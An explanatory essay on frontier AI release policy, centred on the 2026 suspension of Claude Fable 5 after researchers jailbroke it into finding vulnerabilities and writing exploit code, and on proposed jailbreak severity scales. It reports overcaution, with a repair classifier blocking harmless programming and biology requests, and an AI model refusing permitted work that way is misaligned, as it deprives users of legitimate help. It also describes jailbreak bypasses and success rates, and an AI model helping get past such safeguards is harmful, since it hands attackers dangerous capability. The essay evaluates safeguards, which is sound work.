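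In early 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which designs tests of AI safeguards, predicted in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Models were already reaching or nearing human scores on the tests that companies used to show weakness. They reached human level on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, within a year of its release in 2023. Lab-Bench, a biology test, came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75 per cent on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, against about 79 per cent for human experts with internet access.

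Once a model scores above the threshold on a capability test, its developer can't use that test to show that the model is harmless. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that the safety claim would then become "the AI cannot do dangerous things given we're looking at it super hard". He thought the industry was "not at all" ready to support that claim. Geoffrey Irving, research director at the UK institute now called AISI, had written the previous August that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models significantly more advanced than those available then.

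### Thresholds that developers could not rule out

Inability arguments began to fail within months, at first because developers couldn't complete them. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company hadn't yet determined whether the model needed them. Its policy required ASL-3 when a model reached a capability threshold, and also when the company hadn't established that the model was far enough below one. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need ASL-3, but the company started preparing after that model because it thought the next ones were increasingly likely to need it, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

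In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as having reached the company's High threshold in biology, without definite evidence that it had.

The protections on Opus 4 were narrow. They covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and were meant to stop universal jailbreaks that would let someone extract long chains of useful information, not every isolated answer or narrow jailbreak. The main defence was a set of classifiers that monitored inputs and outputs. Kumari reports in *Explained*, a Business Standard article, that classifiers of this kind cut the success rate from 86 to 4.4 per cent in a test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts. About 440 prompts still worked, which is acceptable only if a few answers aren't enough to do serious harm.

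Anthropic also made an inability claim when it released Opus 4, ruling out that the model needed the next level of protection, ASL-4. The safeguards depended on this claim because Anthropic had designed the ASL-3 standard to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. If the model had been dangerous enough for a state to want to steal it, good classifiers on the public product wouldn't have helped much.

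Outsiders had trouble checking the claim because they didn't know where the ASL-4 threshold was. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The post found no public definition in the policy that applied when Opus 4 came out. Anthropic may still have had good evidence that the model was well below the threshold.

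Anthropic's later findings follow the same pattern at a higher level of capability. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, reached the lower of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Neither it nor Mythos 5 reached the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Anthropic therefore relies on safeguards to keep people from getting help with the less demanding kind of weapon, and on the models' inability to help with the more demanding kind.

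OpenAI had less room to argue from inability when it placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity, because Critical is the top level in its framework. Any claim that Astra lacks a dangerous capability has to be about something else, such as improving AI systems without human help, for which OpenAI has a separate threshold. For hacking, the company can argue only from safeguards and from who gets access.

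None of this broke the companies' own rules. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the policies of its members, which include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Under the strong conclusion, that only inability claims withstand adversarial users, the companies would have to hold a model back once it crosses a threshold. Their frameworks let them release it if the safeguards are good enough, which raises the question of what should happen when someone gets past the safeguards.

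### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic couldn't argue that the model lacked dangerous capabilities. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. The safety of public access to Fable 5 therefore depended on its safeguards.

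In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards. It also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attack that got slightly past them would reach only harmless material. (Anthropic calls this a safety margin too, but it is a margin in what the classifiers block, unlike the margin in test scores that supports an inability claim.) Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that the US government, AISI, private organisations and the company's own teams attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak. The company also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks.

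On 12 June, three days after the launch, the government imposed export controls on both models. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that day. The government's letter didn't explain the security concern in any detail.

The cause was a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The bypass was narrow, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it gave access to the rest of the model's hacking ability.

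Anthropic said in its defence that its safeguards had worked as intended, since it had always said that narrow jailbreaks would occur and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually. It also cited tests in which it gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If these results are right, the Amazon researchers got past the safeguards but obtained something they could have got from an older model.

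This is a kind of inability claim about a jailbreak instead of a model, namely that the bypass couldn't give an attacker anything beyond what was already available. Like other inability claims, it depends on how hard someone tried. The comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers got out of Fable 5. The model behind the safeguards could do far more, and someone who kept working on the same bypass might have got more out of it. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but it doesn't describe any attempt to push the technique further.

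The demonstration code also fits awkwardly with Anthropic's categories. In a later post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic lists developing exploits as a high-risk activity that its classifiers should block, but describes every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor. Both could be true if the exploit was trivial. But then the jailbreak is minor mainly because of the comparison with other models, rather than the kind of task it unlocked.

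Outside accounts do not provide an independent test of the comparison. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes what the Amazon researchers obtained as information about how to conduct a cyberattack, which sounds more serious than Anthropic's "routine defensive cybersecurity work". It attributes the claim about weaker models to Anthropic. The article discloses that Andrew Ng, DeepLearning.AI's founder, sits on Amazon's board. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic later reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and considered both extraordinarily strong, but this is Anthropic's summary of their view.

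The order may have reflected more than a technical judgement. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company declined to provide a version of its model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the June order was the first government intervention to lead to the suspension of general access to a model.

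Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore it to selected US organisations, in a letter that cited "significant progress" in the talks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but the government knew who would be using it. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

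The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that the new classifier rejects harmless programming requests more often, and that users had already complained about the original restrictions. After the model's return, some also reported that it wouldn't answer basic biology questions.

It's less clear what the classifier prevents. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models Anthropic had found could do everything in the Amazon report. If Anthropic was right that the bypass added nothing, blocking it barely hinders an attacker. The repair's drawbacks are justified mainly if the bypass could have led to something worse, and Anthropic's account gives little reason to believe that it could.

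The thousands of hours of testing were evidence that Fable 5 had no universal jailbreak. That evidence held up through the suspension, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported in July that another team hadn't found a universal jailbreak either. But the testing was never evidence that the safeguards would block every attempt, and a few researchers at one company got past them almost immediately.

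### Rating a jailbreak by what it adds

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how severe the Amazon finding was. Security teams rate ordinary software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Anthropic proposed a shared scale for jailbreaks in its announcement of Fable 5's return, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) drew practitioners' attention to the proposal.

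Anthropic published a draft of that scale in July, after working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In November the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own scale, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls strikingly similar. Both are for cyber jailbreaks.

| | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum's version 1.0 |
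|---|---|---|
| **What the attacker gains** | Capability gain, and the number of tasks the jailbreak works on | Capability gain, and the range of abilities it unlocks |
| **How easily it could cause harm** | Effort needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could obtain it | Ease of deployment, and ease of discovery |
| **Final rating** | Five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical) | Low to critical |
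| **If the capability gain is zero** | Scoring stops at CJS-0 | The jailbreak has no significance on this scale, and developers handle it under their ordinary policies |

Capability gain means uplift, measured against a baseline that includes what attackers could get from other AI models. In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak gets the top score of 4 if it either produces expert-level results or speeds up experts considerably, with severe consequences if someone misuses the results. The score is lower if only some of the results are good and the attacker needs expertise to tell which. If the gain is zero, the other three measures don't count, so even a jailbreak that anyone could find and use in a minute would be rated informational.

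Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a higher rating. Using a jailbreak to find it with a present-day model gives no capability gain because every security scanner now detects it, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

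The Frontier Model Forum scores each of its four measures from zero to three. Capability gain matters most and sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest of the rating. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model flood a website with traffic. An attacker can already buy that service on the black market, so the gain would be zero unless the model did it better. A jailbreak gets the top score if it makes a protected model roughly as good at hacking as one without safeguards. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would therefore score three, since it would give the attacker something close to Mythos 5.

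If Anthropic's comparison is right, the Amazon finding would score zero on either scale. The scales therefore incorporate Anthropic's position in its dispute with the government, but that doesn't make them wrong. A safety team with a hundred reported jailbreaks has to decide which to fix first, and it makes sense to start with those that would help an attacker most. Kumari reports that Microsoft similarly thinks people should judge an incident's severity by its consequences and not by the technique alone.

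One problem with using the ratings to decide whether a model should stay on the market is that the scores are relative to what else is available, so they can fall while the danger rises. Suppose only one model can find a certain kind of flaw, and a jailbreak of it scores three for capability gain. A year later, another company releases an equally skilled model with hardly any safeguards. The score for the original jailbreak drops to zero, although attackers are better off than before. The new score is correct in the sense that the first company would now achieve little by repairing its jailbreak, but a government that tracked only these scores would think things had improved. Wallace and colleagues had a similar worry about successive releases of open-weight models.

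A capability score based on a single demonstration is also a lower bound. Someone may report a jailbreak after using it on an easy target, without testing it on a hard one. Anthropic partly allows for this by letting graders raise the final level above the calculated one, but not lower it. They may do so, for example, when they think the calculation underestimates the real risk or when the jailbreak could be combined with others. This protection depends on the graders' willingness to use it, and at present most of them would work for the companies whose models failed.

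Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies listen to outside researchers' reports but dispute how severe the problems are, set their own timetables for repairs, and don't guarantee that they will act. A published severity scale would at least give researchers a standard to appeal to. But a company could still dismiss a finding by drawing up a generous list of alternatives already available to attackers, and the researcher would then have to show that those alternatives are less useful to attackers than they look.

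The Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on version 1.0 of the scale yet. It is testing the scale on different jailbreaks and accepting comments until 21 December 2026.

### Withholding, vetting and layered safeguards

If only an inability claim can justify a public release, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra should never have been released. The rule would also block models that may be harmless. It would have kept Opus 4 from the public because Anthropic had not established that the model was safely below the threshold, even though Anthropic had not determined that it was dangerous.

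Buhl and colleagues take a less restrictive position. They think nobody should deploy a sufficiently advanced system until its developer can make an adequate safety case, but they don't insist that the case rest on inability. They also suggest that developers may have to make narrower cases, for particular applications instead of general release. In 2024 they thought adequate safeguards for very dangerous models might require breakthroughs, so their position would probably have led to much the same decisions about such models as the strong version. Under their position, however, better safeguards could change those decisions.

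Withholding a model doesn't remove the need for safeguards, because someone could still steal the weights or an employee could misuse them. For Opus 4, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including two-person authorisation for access to the weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Those controls mainly address sophisticated non-state attackers. A developer that wanted to rely on inability alone would have to avoid training the model, but it usually can't tell in advance that the model will cross a threshold.

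Releasing a model only to vetted users, as with Mythos 5, is a compromise. The developer can check a few organisations much more carefully than it can check the public, and thousands of strangers can't search for a jailbreak in a model they can't reach. Restricted access is still a safeguard, and an attacker could get around it by stealing a vetted customer's account or getting hired by the customer. But the attacker has to do that first, and a developer is more likely to notice strange behaviour among a few dozen known customers than among hundreds of millions.

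Restricting access to a model disadvantages people with legitimate uses who are left out. Security testers do much of what attackers do with hacking tools, and Anthropic blocks many such tasks in Fable 5 until it has better ways of limiting them to people it can trust. A small hospital's IT department would probably benefit a good deal from a model that finds flaws in its systems, but developers are unlikely to choose it as a partner.

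Anthropic argues that finding and responsibly disclosing vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers, and cites the US government's view that disclosure is "in the vast majority of cases" in the national interest. This is a good argument for letting the public use a model to find ordinary flaws. It doesn't extend easily to flaws that no other model can find, since an attacker who finds one has no reason to disclose it. Anthropic seems to accept this, because Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block searches for them.

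Supporters of layered safeguards reply that the strong version requires something no company can provide. Anthropic objected to the suspension, writing that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt all new releases by the leading developers. Independent test results make that prediction plausible. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests how well models withstand jailbreaks. In November 2026, it put the chance that a single attempt would get help with chemical weapons at 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts succeeded or failed independently, an attacker would need about 50 tries against Astra, or 12 against Neon, for an even chance of at least one success. A single success might not be of much use to an attacker, but a rule against any bypass would keep both models off the market.

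Someone who accepts the strong version of the argument could agree with all of this and conclude that companies shouldn't release models above the threshold. Stopping every such release is a flaw in a standard only if the releases are worth their risk, which is the point in dispute. A reply to the strong version therefore has to include an estimate of the harm that layered safeguards would let through.

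Anthropic estimates that its safeguards make the risk from Fable 5 comparable to that from models already on the market. It combines several defences, so if a person gets past the classifiers, the model may still refuse, as it was trained to, and monitoring may catch what both miss. But the comparison holds only while nobody has a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expects someone to find one eventually, and that person would have access to most of Mythos 5's capabilities until the company noticed and responded. The estimate therefore depends on how long that would take.

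The suspension provides some evidence on this. Anthropic shut off two models worldwide on the day it received the order, and within 18 days it had a new classifier in place that the government accepted. Both responses were faster than the one month that Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues assumed in their simulation.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows how a quick response limits public access to a model's unprotected abilities. Suppose there's a 30 per cent chance each year that someone finds a universal jailbreak, that the developer learns of it immediately, and that a repair takes 18 days. The public then has access for an average of about five days a year (0.3 × 18), compared with 365 if there were no safeguards. If the finder keeps the jailbreak secret for three months before the developer notices, the average rises to about 32 days (0.3 × 108), though probably for far fewer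 people. These averages can be misleading, because most years would have no days of access and a bad year would have all 18 or 108. Even 18 days would be too slow for harms that arrive within days.

The June response was also unusually easy to start. The Amazon researchers didn't hide their discovery, as criminals might have, and the government forced the shutdown over the company's objections. A developer that chose to shut down a model itself would lose revenue and annoy its customers, possibly over a finding that turned out to be trivial. Anthropic has since promised to begin preliminary countermeasures immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe class, and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Its example of that class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. The promise leaves open what the company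 would do about an equally capable jailbreak that nobody has used yet.

For release policy, the most practical difference between the two positions may be who has to be convinced before a launch. Anthropic says it wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. It has offered designated government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards, so they can test both. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models also went through a government-required preview before their wider release in July. *Fable's Return and Fallout* doubts that governments should intervene in releases at all, partly because a few large companies could shape the rules, but agrees that companies need to know the standard in advance.

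Such a process would need to settle in advance what a bypass has to unlock before a model comes off the market. If unlocking anything is enough, the government has in effect adopted the strong version, and companies could release only models that are unable to do the dangerous task. If the bypass has to unlock something that attackers can't already get, every disputed jailbreak will become an argument about capabilities, as happened in June, and somebody other than the developer will have to be able to compare what it unlocks with what was already available to them.
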